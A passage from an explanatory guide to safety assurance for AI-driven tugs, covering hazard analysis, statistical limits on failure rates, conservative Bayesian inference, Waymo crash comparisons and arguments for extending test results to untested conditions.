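The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas, but the unknown one is harder to shrink because nobody can measure it directly. Its size also depends on how often the tugs meet the hazardous situations it contains, not on how many someone could imagine, so a situation that occurs every week matters more than a thousand that never occur on the site.

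### The tug's hazard table

Neither HAZOP nor STPA includes a way to rank the findings, as Heikkilä and colleagues point out. The company therefore puts its findings in a table, with columns for the evidence:

| Hazard | Conditions | Severity | Evidence held | Evidence missing | Argument that could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI misses a person | Upright, in daylight | Death | No failure to stop in 300,000 hours, nine-tenths of them simulated | Number of encounters; distance to spare at each stop | Statistics: enough encounters to limit the failure rate |
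| AI misses a person | Kneeling behind a trailer | Death | None | Staged runs with dummies | Fallback: the laser scanner stops the tug anyway |
| AI misses a person | Grey overalls in moderate rain | Death | Separate tests of overalls and of rain | Tests of both together | Extension: results also hold for combinations between the tested ones |
| Tug departs with someone at the coupling | Every change of trailer | Death | Tests of the latch sensor | How people really couple trailers | Design: the button prevents departure until they step out |
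| Tug stops too late | Dusty road | Serious injury | Brake tests in the wet | Braking and reaction times in dust | Physics: a speed limit calculated from the worst measured values |
| AI misses a person | Not yet on the list | Death | None | Unknown | Fallback and low speed, which work whatever the cause |

The company should address the risks to the kneeling mechanic and at the coupling first, since both could be fatal and it knows almost nothing about either. The button costs little and may remove the need to study people's habits at the coupling. The scanner would protect the kneeling mechanic only if it can detect someone that low, so the company has to test both the scanner and the AI with the dummy.

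Sometimes changing the site is easier than collecting the evidence. Pandey and colleagues rated their safety goals by how severe the harm could be, how often people face the danger, and how well someone could still prevent the harm. The scale runs from QM, where ordinary quality management is enough, through levels A to D. For the depot's sensors, the rating was C when vans drove at 10 to 25 mph and people could walk anywhere. Restricting where people walk lowered the rating to A, and also keeping the vans below 10 mph lowered it to QM.

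Such ratings don't depend on how much anyone knows about a hazard. A hazard with ten years of data gets the same letter as one with none if the harm, exposure and chance of averting it are the same. The company's table therefore needs a separate column for missing evidence.

### When to stop looking

The table's last row will always apply. SACE's argument pattern includes the claim that the team has identified all hazardous scenarios, and supports it with the analysis itself and a check by an independent reviewer or by simulation. This evidence shows that the team was careful, but they may still have missed a scenario. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote the templates for Dstl, list unaddressed hazards among the reasons to doubt a case.

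The STPA handbook claims that its four categories of unsafe control action are complete. Even if they are, each category can occur in countless contexts. An analysis can also miss hazards that fall outside its scope. Berger's worked example assumes daylight and leaves out winter weather to stay short enough for teaching, so a company that copied its scope would not consider ice.

A discovery curve gives some guidance on when to stop looking for hazards. Suppose five workshops find 12, 6, 3, 1 and 0 new hazards. The curve has gone flat, but perhaps only because these people have run out of ideas. If the company invites a night cleaner to a sixth workshop and the group finds four more, the flat curve was misleading. Changing the people or the method before trusting a flat curve is safer.

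A formula by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the situations logged in trials to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. Suppose attendants log 200 awkward encounters and sort them into kinds, six of which occurred only once. The chance is then roughly 6/200, or 3%. The estimate is valid only if conditions stay the same, and it depends on how finely the attendants sort the encounters. It does not measure how dangerous the new kind would be.

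If two teams look for hazards independently, the overlap between their lists gives another estimate of how many hazards both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 15/0.6 = 25 in total. Together the teams found 23, so about two hazards remain unfound.

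This calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, teams tend to find the same easy hazards and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. If there were another ten hazards that neither team could have thought of, the estimate would still be 25.

Incident databases contain events that nobody in a workshop would have imagined. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that uses a large language model to draft hazard scenarios from reports in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Experts review every scenario before it enters a certification document. The tug company could make similar use of accident records from tractors with human drivers. These records would show where people get hurt, but not which people an AI overlooks. Databases also contain only events that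 somebody noticed and reported, so they would miss a tug passing just behind a mechanic whom the AI never detected and who had his back turned.

Language models can reduce the work of the search. Developers of machine-learning products rarely use methods like STPA, which need scarce experts and a lot of labour, so Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose using language models for part of it. But two teams that use the same model are no longer independent, and a model may write a hundred variations on the pedestrian without mentioning the coupling. The tool also brings its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool and finds, among other things, that a tampered system description can steer the analysis.

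None of these checks can justify a claim to have found all hazards. But the company can state who looked, which methods they used, when they stopped and how many hazards they found in the last few rounds, so that a reader can judge how thorough the search was.

### Finding hazards by running the system

An engineer might object that most of this is paperwork, because nobody can tell from a design document that a neural network will fail to detect someone in grey overalls in the rain. People discover such failures by running the system.

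The objection holds for the conditions that make the AI fail, but not for the ways a tug can hurt someone. A tug can strike a person, crush her against something, run her over or drop a load on her, and the company can list nearly all such harms before a tug has moved. It can then use the list to decide what to watch for in a trial. Without the list, attendants might record only collisions and ignore a tug that set off while someone's hand was still at the coupling.

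Trials also expose people to the hazards they are supposed to reveal, so they should start where a surprise does little harm. Pandey and colleagues recommend starting the depot's vans at low speed with pedestrian access restricted, then raising the speed, and only then letting people walk freely. They base this order on their ratings, not on trial results. The tug company might begin with dummies on an empty site, continue at 5 km/h with an attendant who carries a stop button, and then go up to 10 km/h. The company adds any new kind of near miss to the hazard table and decides whether to go back a stage.

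This approach doesn't require the company to claim that its hazard list is complete, but it requires the company to record which conditions each stage contained. If people kneel in a tug's path 20 times a year, a month at 5 km/h probably contained only one or two such cases, so a month without a near miss is weak evidence that the tug handles them safely.

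## How much risk tests and operating records can rule out

The company can judge its whole record in the same way as that quiet month. No tug struck anyone in 30,000 hours on the site and 270,000 in simulation. This may be because the tugs are safe, but a dangerous fleet could have had the same record by luck. The company needs to know how dangerous the fleet could be and still plausibly go that long without striking anyone.

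### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the fleet strikes people at a steady average rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance of an hour without a strike is about 1 − λ, so the chance of *n* hours without one is about (1 − λ)^*n*, which is very nearly e^(−λ*n*) when λ is small.

Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They reject any rate that would leave a record this clean less than one time in twenty. Setting e^(−λ*n*) to 0.05 gives λ*n* = ln 20, which is 2.996, so:

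95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3/*n*

| Record without a strike | 95% upper limit on the rate | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 site hours | 1 in 10,000 hours | 100 times too high |
| 300,000 hours, with full credit for simulation | 1 in 100,000 hours | 10 times too high |
| 3 million hours | 1 in 1 million hours | On target |

The four tugs would take 300 years to drive 3 million hours. Even the middle row is optimistic, because it counts a simulated hour as equal to a real one. The company would have to justify that assumption separately.

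The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate. The true rate may be far lower, but the record isn't enough to establish that. The "95%" means that a fleet with a rate above the limit would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of producing a record this clean, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. A fleet that struck someone every 30,000 hours on average, 33 times the target rate, would still have a 37% chance of a clean record on the site.

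One strike raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would then need 4.7 million hours. It would probably repair the software and start counting again instead. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how engineers do this with the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. After a failure, they take the system offline, fix it, and begin a new sequence of tests.

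### Same system, same conditions, independent trials

The bound holds only if the hours come from the system the claim is about. If software version 3.2 drove only the last 5,000 site hours, the bound for that version is 6 in 10,000, and the company needs a further argument to count hours from earlier versions.

Each kind of condition must also occur as often in the test or operating hours as it will in future use. Engineers call these frequencies the operational profile. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that testers must draw their tests at random from an accurate profile, and that simply using the system "randomly" doesn't achieve this. They also require a test rig that reproduces the real environment and a reliable way to tell success from failure. They consider these requirements very hard to meet, even for a modest target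 of one failure in a thousand demands.

Using tests and operating records to rule out risk assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, and attackers deliberately break that assumption. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) think that evidence from trials and experience is unlikely to be enough by itself, especially when there are security threats. If nobody on the site has worn a jacket designed to trick the system in ten years, the company can't use that record to predict how the system will respond when somebody does.

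Independence is the easiest assumption to overlook. Suppose a tug meets the same storeman at the same crossing at eight every morning. If the AI recognises him on Monday, it will very likely recognise him on Tuesday, so the second meeting adds little evidence. If every ten hours in the record provided only as much evidence as one independent hour, the 300,000 hours would count as 30,000, and the limit would rise back to 1 in 10,000.

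An assessor who doubts that the tests are independent can include that doubt in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a method in which the assessor states how confident they are that the tests are independent, or that one result makes a similar one more or less likely. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the system that is consistent with those beliefs. If the assessor has no doubt that the tests are independent, the result is the same as when independence is assumed.

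### Counting encounters instead of hours

Part of the company's difficulty is that it counts operating hours, and nobody is present during most of them. At 20 encounters a year with someone kneeling, 3 million hours would include 6,000 such encounters. The company could stage 6,000 encounters with a dummy in 500 hours, at five minutes each.

The same bound works for encounters. If the AI stops in all of 50 staged runs, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/50, or 6%. At 20 encounters a year with kneeling people, and without the laser scanner, that would mean up to 1.2 strikes a year, against an allowance of 0.01. After 6,000 runs without a miss, the limit falls to 1 in 2,000, or 0.01 strikes a year. Encounters with kneeling people alone could then use up the whole allowance, so the company would want either more runs or to count the protection the scanner adds.

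This greatly reduces the amount of testing needed, but the staged encounters have to be a fair sample of the real ones, with different clothes, postures, trailers and light. Stopping 6,000 times for the same dummy in the same spot is closer to one test than to 6,000. The company also can't stage encounters that are missing from its hazard list, and ordinary driving includes some of those.

### Failure rates too low to test

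The tug's target is lenient by aviation standards. A catastrophic failure of an airliner must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the working life of all the aircraft of its type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into roughly one failure per billion flying hours. A billion hours is around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system running day and night. The zero-failure bound requires three times as many hours, all without a failure.

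Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out the problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an assessor with no prior knowledge of a system treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After *n* hours without a failure, the plausibility of a rate λ is proportional to e^(−λ*n*). Averaging the chance of surviving another *n* hours over all those rates gives *n*/(*n* + *n*), or one half. So a system that has run for a year without failing has, on this evidence alone, an even chance of running for another year without failing.

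In the same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which rules out two apparent ways to avoid so much testing. They found that extrapolating from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults still takes too much testing. Running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates together is valid only if the programs fail independently, and testing can't confirm that at such low rates because it would have to observe the programs failing together.

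Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of 3/*n*, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show a death rate one-tenth as high, the fleet would need ten times the miles.

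### Adding what is known about the design

Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft, which have turned out to be very safe. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this works because nobody relies on testing alone. Engineers examine the design and how it was built until they have good reason to believe that it contains few faults or none, and the assessor starts from that belief instead of from ignorance.

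Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines a test record with θ, the assessor's probability, before testing, that the system has no fault that could cause the failure in question. If there is a fault, the assessor doesn't know how often it would cause a failure, and guessing could make the prediction too optimistic. CBI therefore assumes the failure rate that makes the prediction worst.

Suppose that a faulty system has a chance *s* of getting through *n* hours without failing. The probability of *n* clean hours is then θ + (1 − θ)*s*, and the probability of 2*n* clean hours is θ + (1 − θ)*s*². Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of surviving another *n* hours after a clean record of *n*. With *r* = θ/(1 − θ), this becomes:

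chance of surviving as long again = (*r* + *s*²)/(*r* + *s*)

If *s* is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean record nearly rules it out. If *s* is close to 1, the fault is so rare that it probably won't matter in the next *n* hours either. The worst value lies in between. Calculus gives the condition *s*² + 2*rs* − *r* = 0, so *s* = √(*r*² + *r*) − *r*. At that point the chance works out to exactly 2*s*:

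worst-case chance = 2(√(*r*² + *r*) − *r*)

An assessor who spread his belief over several values of *s* couldn't get a lower answer, because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo published this approach to fault-freeness in 2013.

| Probability of no fault (θ) | Worst-case chance of surviving as long again |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% |
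| 0.1 | 48.1% |
| 0.01 | 18.2% |

For the tugs, "as long again" means another 30,000 hours on the site, or three years. A fleet running exactly at the target rate would have a 97.0% chance of striking nobody in that time. If the company could justify a θ of 0.9, its three years without a strike would support a prediction of about the same chance for the next three. Showing that the fleet meets the target with the zero-failure bound would take 300 years. At a θ of 0.5, the worst case is a fault that causes a strike about every 34,000 hours, which could have stayed hidden for three years and still hurt someone in the next three.

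Most of this confidence comes from θ and little from the driving. Bloomfield and Rushby say that after *n* clean hours, an assessor who started out 95% confident can expect another 10*n*. Extending the formula to those 10*n* hours gives a worst-case probability of about 96% that the system won't fail during them. But before the first test, the assessor was already 95% sure that the system would never fail. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on where the 95% came from than on the length of the record.

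Bloomfield and Rushby also describe "bootstrapping", in which the operator claims only what it needs for the next period. A new system may have few copies in service, so confidence in 100,000 hours of operation may be enough for its first year. If that year passes without a failure, the longer record supports a claim about the next year with a larger fleet. For the tug, the claim covers the next twelve months, or 10,000 hours. With a θ of 0.9, the worst-case chance of striking nobody in that year is 98.9%, compared with 99.0% for a fleet exactly at the target.

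The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and accept that even a well-founded version exposes early users to more risk than later ones. They consider this ethically sound as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day. The starting θ therefore matters to the staff on the site, because an error in it could endanger those who walk there in the first year.

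### When the system is certainly not perfect

A reactor's shutdown system may be simple enough to contain no faults, but a neural network built to detect people in camera images almost certainly misses some of them. A realistic θ for the network is therefore close to zero, which leaves almost no guarantee.

The simplest repair is to let θ be the probability that the failure rate is at most some tiny value ε, rather than exactly zero. The same algebra gives the old answer multiplied by e^(−ε*n*), the chance that a system failing at the rate ε survives *n* hours. If ε is one strike per 10 million hours, a tenth of the target, the 97.4% chance of surviving another 30,000 hours becomes 97.1%.

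If an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, a very long record without failures has two possible explanations. The AI may be extremely good, or the tests may keep repeating the same easy case. If the assessor has also ruled out perfection, the first explanation becomes less plausible as the record grows. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* shows that further success can then eventually lower confidence in the system. This doesn't happen if the assessor accepts that the system may be perfect.

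Other variants of CBI start from different knowledge. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists versions for classifiers and for vehicles whose software changes. When the software changes, the assessor may count an older version's safe operation if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) deals with records that contain failures. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and gives each a probability. One failure rules out the fault-free range, so the worst-case chance of survival falls towards zero as the assessor looks further ahead, instead of levelling off.

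All of these still need a defensible starting belief. For conventional software, that belief comes from understanding how the program works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider currently infeasible for machine learning. They would rather hold a strong starting belief about a simple component that guards the AI. On the tug, an engineer could plausibly be 90% sure that a bumper switch and its wiring have no design fault, but would have no comparable grounds for that confidence in the camera software.

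### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Few AI systems have an operating record long enough to draw strong statistical conclusions from. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is an exception. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, just under Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crash rates with human drivers' covers the first 56.7 million of those miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted crashes into eleven types and based the human benchmark on state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries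 than human drivers would have had.

That study came from Waymo's own researchers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did a separate analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which has not yet been through peer review. Until June 2025, US rules required driverless-taxi companies to report even a scratched bumper, whereas human drivers leave many crashes unreported. So they read the reports and kept only the crashes that, in their judgement, a reasonable person would have told the police about. They then compared about 50 million Waymo miles, from 2021 to 2024, with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways:

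| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a fraction of the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. The pedestrian row, which matters most to someone planning a driverless tug, is inconclusive because its interval runs from far better to considerably worse. Waymo's own later figures are clearer, with 7 crashes that injured pedestrians up to June 2026, compared with 93 expected from the human benchmark.

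The comparison depends heavily on the human crash rate used as the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment, and their area includes Oakland and other places around the bay. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but combining Waymo's crash rate from one with the human rate from the other would give a meaningless result.

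Human crash rates also vary by time of day, peaking between midnight and 4 a.m. in Waymo's *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Comparing taxis with a whole-day average therefore understates the safety of those that drive mostly at night and overstates the safety of those that drive mostly by day. Both benchmarks also include drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate can show that the taxis improve on present traffic, but not that they drive as well as a careful, sober person.

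The injury figures are also hard to interpret because some of the taxis were empty. In the 64 crashes, 31 of the Waymo cars had nobody inside, which left fewer people who could be injured. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount.

Other companies are harder to judge because they publish few or no mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. It can cover every company that reports to the US regulator, but it can't show whether any company's vehicles crash less often than human drivers do.

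Another weakness of the Waymo record for an assurance case is that it pools many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for useful statistics. The pooled record is therefore better evidence that Waymo's process for developing and approving software works than that its latest release is safe. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and uses the crash statistics afterwards to check that process.

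### What the record cannot yet show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. By the rule of 3/*n*, that gives an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in about 2.2 per 100 million miles. A taxi fleet with the same fatal crash rate as those drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of going 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

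Waymo says that 271.3 million miles is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it reports deaths together with serious injuries. The combined rate is 95% below the benchmark, with about 3 crashes instead of the expected 58. This would imply a similar reduction in deaths if the taxis prevented fatal and serious-injury crashes in the same proportion, but the combined figure can't show that they do.

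The mileage is now close to enough for a comparison with human drivers, so a single death can change the result. One fatal crash in 271.3 million miles would put the 95% upper limit at about 1.7 per 100 million miles, below the human rate of 2.2, but two would raise it to 2.3. The result also depends on which deaths are counted. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes the only death in Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. His death belongs in a count of all fatal crashes involving a Waymo car, but not in a count of people killed by one.

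## Arguing from tested conditions to untested ones

Waymo's crash rates come from 271.3 million miles in the cities where its taxis have driven. Anyone who applies those rates to a new city needs a reason to expect similar driving there, and driving more miles in the old cities won't give them one. The tug company has the same problem with parts of its own site.

Suppose the company has now staged runs with dummies and sorted its site's conditions by four lighting levels (daylight, low sun, dusk and lamps after dark), three road surfaces (dry, wet and dusty) and five postures (standing, walking, bending, kneeling and lying). This gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations, or cells. The company tested 54 cells, and the AI stopped every time. The six untested cells contain people bending, kneeling or lying on a wet road at dusk or after dark, because it never rained on an evening when the test crew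 was working.

The six untested cells account for only 2% of operating hours. Someone enters a tug's path about once in ten hours, in these cells as elsewhere. If the AI always failed there, and nothing else stopped the tug, the strike rate would be:

0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 per hour

That is 2,000 times the target, or 20 people a year, from a fleet with a perfect record in 98% of its hours.

| AI's miss rate in the six cells | Strikes per hour | Compared with the target |
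|---|---|---|
| Always misses | 0.002 | 2,000 times too high |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0002 | 200 times too high |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00002 | 20 times too high |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.000001 | On target, with nothing left for the other 54 cells |

An extension argument for these cells therefore has to support a miss rate below 1 in 2,000. A general feeling that the AI copes well with darkness and with rain doesn't come close. The company could try five kinds of argument:

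| Argument | What the company might write | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The AI stopped for a sample of people in this cell, so it will stop for the others | The people in one cell are alike in every way that affects the AI |
| Closeness | The AI stopped in conditions only slightly different from these | Its output changes little over that difference |
| Worst case | The AI stopped in harder conditions than these | Those conditions really are harder for the AI |
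| Simulation | The AI stopped on simulated wet nights | The simulator reproduces whatever the AI's decision depends on |
| Similarity | The same software works on wet nights at a port | The port and the site don't differ in anything that matters |

### Coverage

A coverage argument extends a result from the sampled members of a cell to the rest of that cell. By itself, it can't support claims about the six cells with no samples, and it can also fail in the other 54.

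The company divided its conditions by features that people can see and name. The network may depend on something else, such as the contrast between clothing and road. If every dummy wore orange, the cell for kneeling on a dry road at dusk counts as covered, but the AI may still miss a mechanic in grey kneeling there.

To check the premise, the company can vary everything else within a cell and see how much the results change. The distance at which the AI first detects the dummy is a more useful measure than whether the tug stopped, since the tug stopped in every test. If that distance ranges from 6 m to 20 m within one cell, the cell mixes unlike conditions and the company should split it. Splitting every cell by three types of clothing would turn 60 cells into 180.

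Dividing conditions into cells also doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the company staged 100 runs in each of the 54 cells without a miss, and encounters are spread evenly across the cells. By the 3/*n* rule, 5,400 clean runs put an upper bound of 1 in 1,800 on the miss rate. With about one encounter every ten hours, that bound is still 54 times the target.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give a worked example of coverage for a component that detects road signs for a driverless car. The example is part of AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. They require images for every viable combination of features such as rain, fog, glare and viewing angle, then count the images they have. Too few show heavy rain, so they add synthetic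 ones. The count is then complete, but the argument for heavy rain now also depends on the network responding to synthetic rain as it would to real rain.

Some systems can't be divided into cells. Richard and colleagues point out that established testing requires a space that testers can divide or bound well enough for a sample to represent the whole, even if they can't list every possible behaviour. That condition holds less well for an AI agent that chooses its own sources and tools and remembers earlier sessions.

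### A reliability model built from cells

The calculation for the six cells is a crude version of a published method. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate λ, the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong in real use:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op*ₘ*λ*ₘ*

Here Op*ᵢ* is the share of real inputs that fall in cell *i* (the operational profile), and λ*ᵢ* is the probability of a wrong answer within that cell. On the tug, 54 cells have a λ*ᵢ* of 0 and together receive 98% of inputs, while six have a λ*ᵢ* of 1 and together receive 2%, so λ = 0.02 per encounter. An earlier version, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), drew on partition-based testing, an older technique for ordinary software. The method's new step is to estimate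 the failure rate inside each cell by measuring robustness, meaning how consistently the classifier gives the right answer when its input changes slightly.

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same right answer. This relies on an observation about real image datasets: any two images with different right answers lie at least a minimum distance apart.
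2. Estimate each cell's share of real use. Kernel density estimation replaces each collected data point with a small hump and adds the humps together, which gives a smooth map of where inputs are common.
3. Estimate each cell's failure rate by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting the wrong answers.
4. Multiply, add up, and carry the uncertainty of each estimate through to the total.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a puzzle set by Siemens, in which a classifier sorts points on a square into two classes. They cut the square into 62,500 cells. The classifier got 1.8% of its test points wrong. The method estimated that it would get 0.49% of future points wrong, with cells weighted by real use. With equal weights, the estimate was 0.30%. Weighting by real use raised the estimate because most errors lie near the border between the classes, where the data are also densest.

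They report a 97.5% upper limit of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. This matches their formula only if the column they label "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the limit is about 0.88%.

Cells without any data are harder to assess because nobody has recorded the right answer for them. Dong and colleagues draw random inputs from each such cell and treat the classifier's most common answer as correct. They assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. But if a classifier mistook a kneeling mechanic for empty road throughout a cell, "empty road" would be its most common answer, and the method would count no errors there. This may partly explain why the estimate in the puzzle is so far below the test error, a gap that Dong and colleagues attribute to the classifier's robustness. They accept that their assumption is strong if the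 classifier performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label inputs there.

The method changes when the inputs are photographs. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and just dividing the range of each number in two would produce 2^196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second neural network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and then test a random sample of small regions around images they already have. This makes the calculation possible, but the result covers only the small regions around collected images, so it does not cover, for example, a wet night on which nobody took a picture.

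Dong and colleagues tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its own docking cage, and on a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. On both, they compared normal training with adversarial training, which adds deliberately distorted images to make a network more robust. Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure rate. On the wheeled robot, it cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust but useless, and they warn that a loss of precision this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

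The remaining assumptions are about the data. The method assumes that the collected images represent real use, whereas developers usually collect balanced sets with similar numbers of each class. It also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell and that the estimates for different cells are independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. The method covers only classification, so a tug could classify a mechanic correctly and still hit him because it did so a second too late, or judged him to be a metre to one side of where he was.

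### Closeness

Engineers can support a closeness argument by testing a sample of slightly altered versions of known images. Formal verification is stricter because engineers prove mathematically that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer.

The fifth stage of AMLAS uses both tests and proofs. Its argument pattern divides the top-level claim, "the safety requirement is satisfied", into smaller claims. For tests, the developers must show that the model passes, that the test data are good enough for the intended use, and that the test platform resembles the real one. For a proof, they must show that the property holds, that it expresses what the safety requirement was meant to ensure, and that the mathematical model matches the actual network and its surroundings. A separate claim is that the people who verify the model work independently of those who developed it. If developers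 have seen the verification images, a good score may only show that they tuned the network to those images.

In the road-sign example, fog is the hard case. A tool called DeepCert adds increasing amounts of artificial fog to each verification image and can prove that the classification doesn't change below a certain level. Paterson and colleagues give an illustrative curve, not a measured one, in which the detector fails its requirement above a fog level of 0.5. If normal operation never produces thicker fog than that, the developers can argue that the detector is robust enough. The guarantee applies to the images in the verification set, under DeepCert's mathematical description of fog, and someone still has to work out how thick real fog is at a level of 0.5.

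Paterson and colleagues also note that formal verification doesn't yet scale to the networks in many industrial products, and that small changes in pixels can have little to do with changes that matter for safety. For example, a mechanic who kneels down changes thousands of pixels at once, so a proof about slight camera noise in an image of him standing doesn't apply when he kneels.

For the tug's six cells, a closeness argument might start from wet roads on a dull day, where the company has tested, and extend the result down to lamplight. Suppose the AI gives each possible person a score from 0 to 1 and stops the tug at 0.5 or more. On a wet road at 800 lux, every dummy scored at least 0.8. Suppose also that the company has proved that the score changes by at most 0.1, up or down, each time the light halves or doubles:

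| Light on the road | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|
| 800 lux (tested) | 0.8 |
| 400 lux | 0.7 |
| 200 lux | 0.6 |
| 100 lux | 0.5 |
| 50 lux | 0.4 |
| 25 lux (lamps after dark) | 0.3 |

The guarantee ends at 100 lux, a light level reached at dusk. To extend it to the light level of the lamps, the company would have to either prove a drop of at most 0.06 per halving or test at 50 lux as well. If the dummies also scored at least 0.8 at 50 lux, the guarantee from that point would extend down past the level of the lamps and up to 400 lux, overlapping the guarantee from 800 lux.

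This arithmetic depends on the limit of 0.1. Measuring a few drops of 0.1 doesn't establish that limit, since the score might collapse between two measured levels. The company needs a proof of the limit, or a reason in the network's design why it holds. The calculation also assumes that darkness is the only thing that changes. Darkening a picture taken on a dull day doesn't add the streaks and reflections that lamps produce on wet tarmac.

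Even if the proof holds, it applies only to people who scored 0.8. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 2,000, the company would still need about 6,000 varied encounters on wet roads, all with that score. The closeness argument helps by letting the crew run most of those encounters by day.

### Worst case

The company used a worst-case argument when it tested the brakes at full load on the steepest ramp. It follows from physics that a heavier load or a steeper ramp makes braking harder, so a test under these conditions also covered lighter loads and gentler ramps.

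Nobody has a ranking like that for a neural network. The AI may do worse in low sun, when long shadows cross the road, than with a person lying on a dusty road after dark, which the company might assume is the hardest case because people find it hard to see. Variables like brightness can cause trouble at both ends of their range, and may also do so in the middle, so testing only at the darkest level isn't enough.

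Paterson and colleagues recommend looking for hard cases among combinations of conditions that are difficult for human drivers or have caused earlier automated systems to fail, such as an obscured sign in fog and poor light. This is a sensible way to find failures, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the network can handle easier conditions, because conditions that are easier for people can still be hard for this network.

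The company could test whether its ranking holds by staging runs at ten light levels and measuring the detection distance at each. If the distance falls steadily as the light fades, the ranking gains some support. A single reversal, such as a longer distance at 25 lux than at 50, refutes the ranking for that range, and the company can no longer use the darkest test to cover the others.

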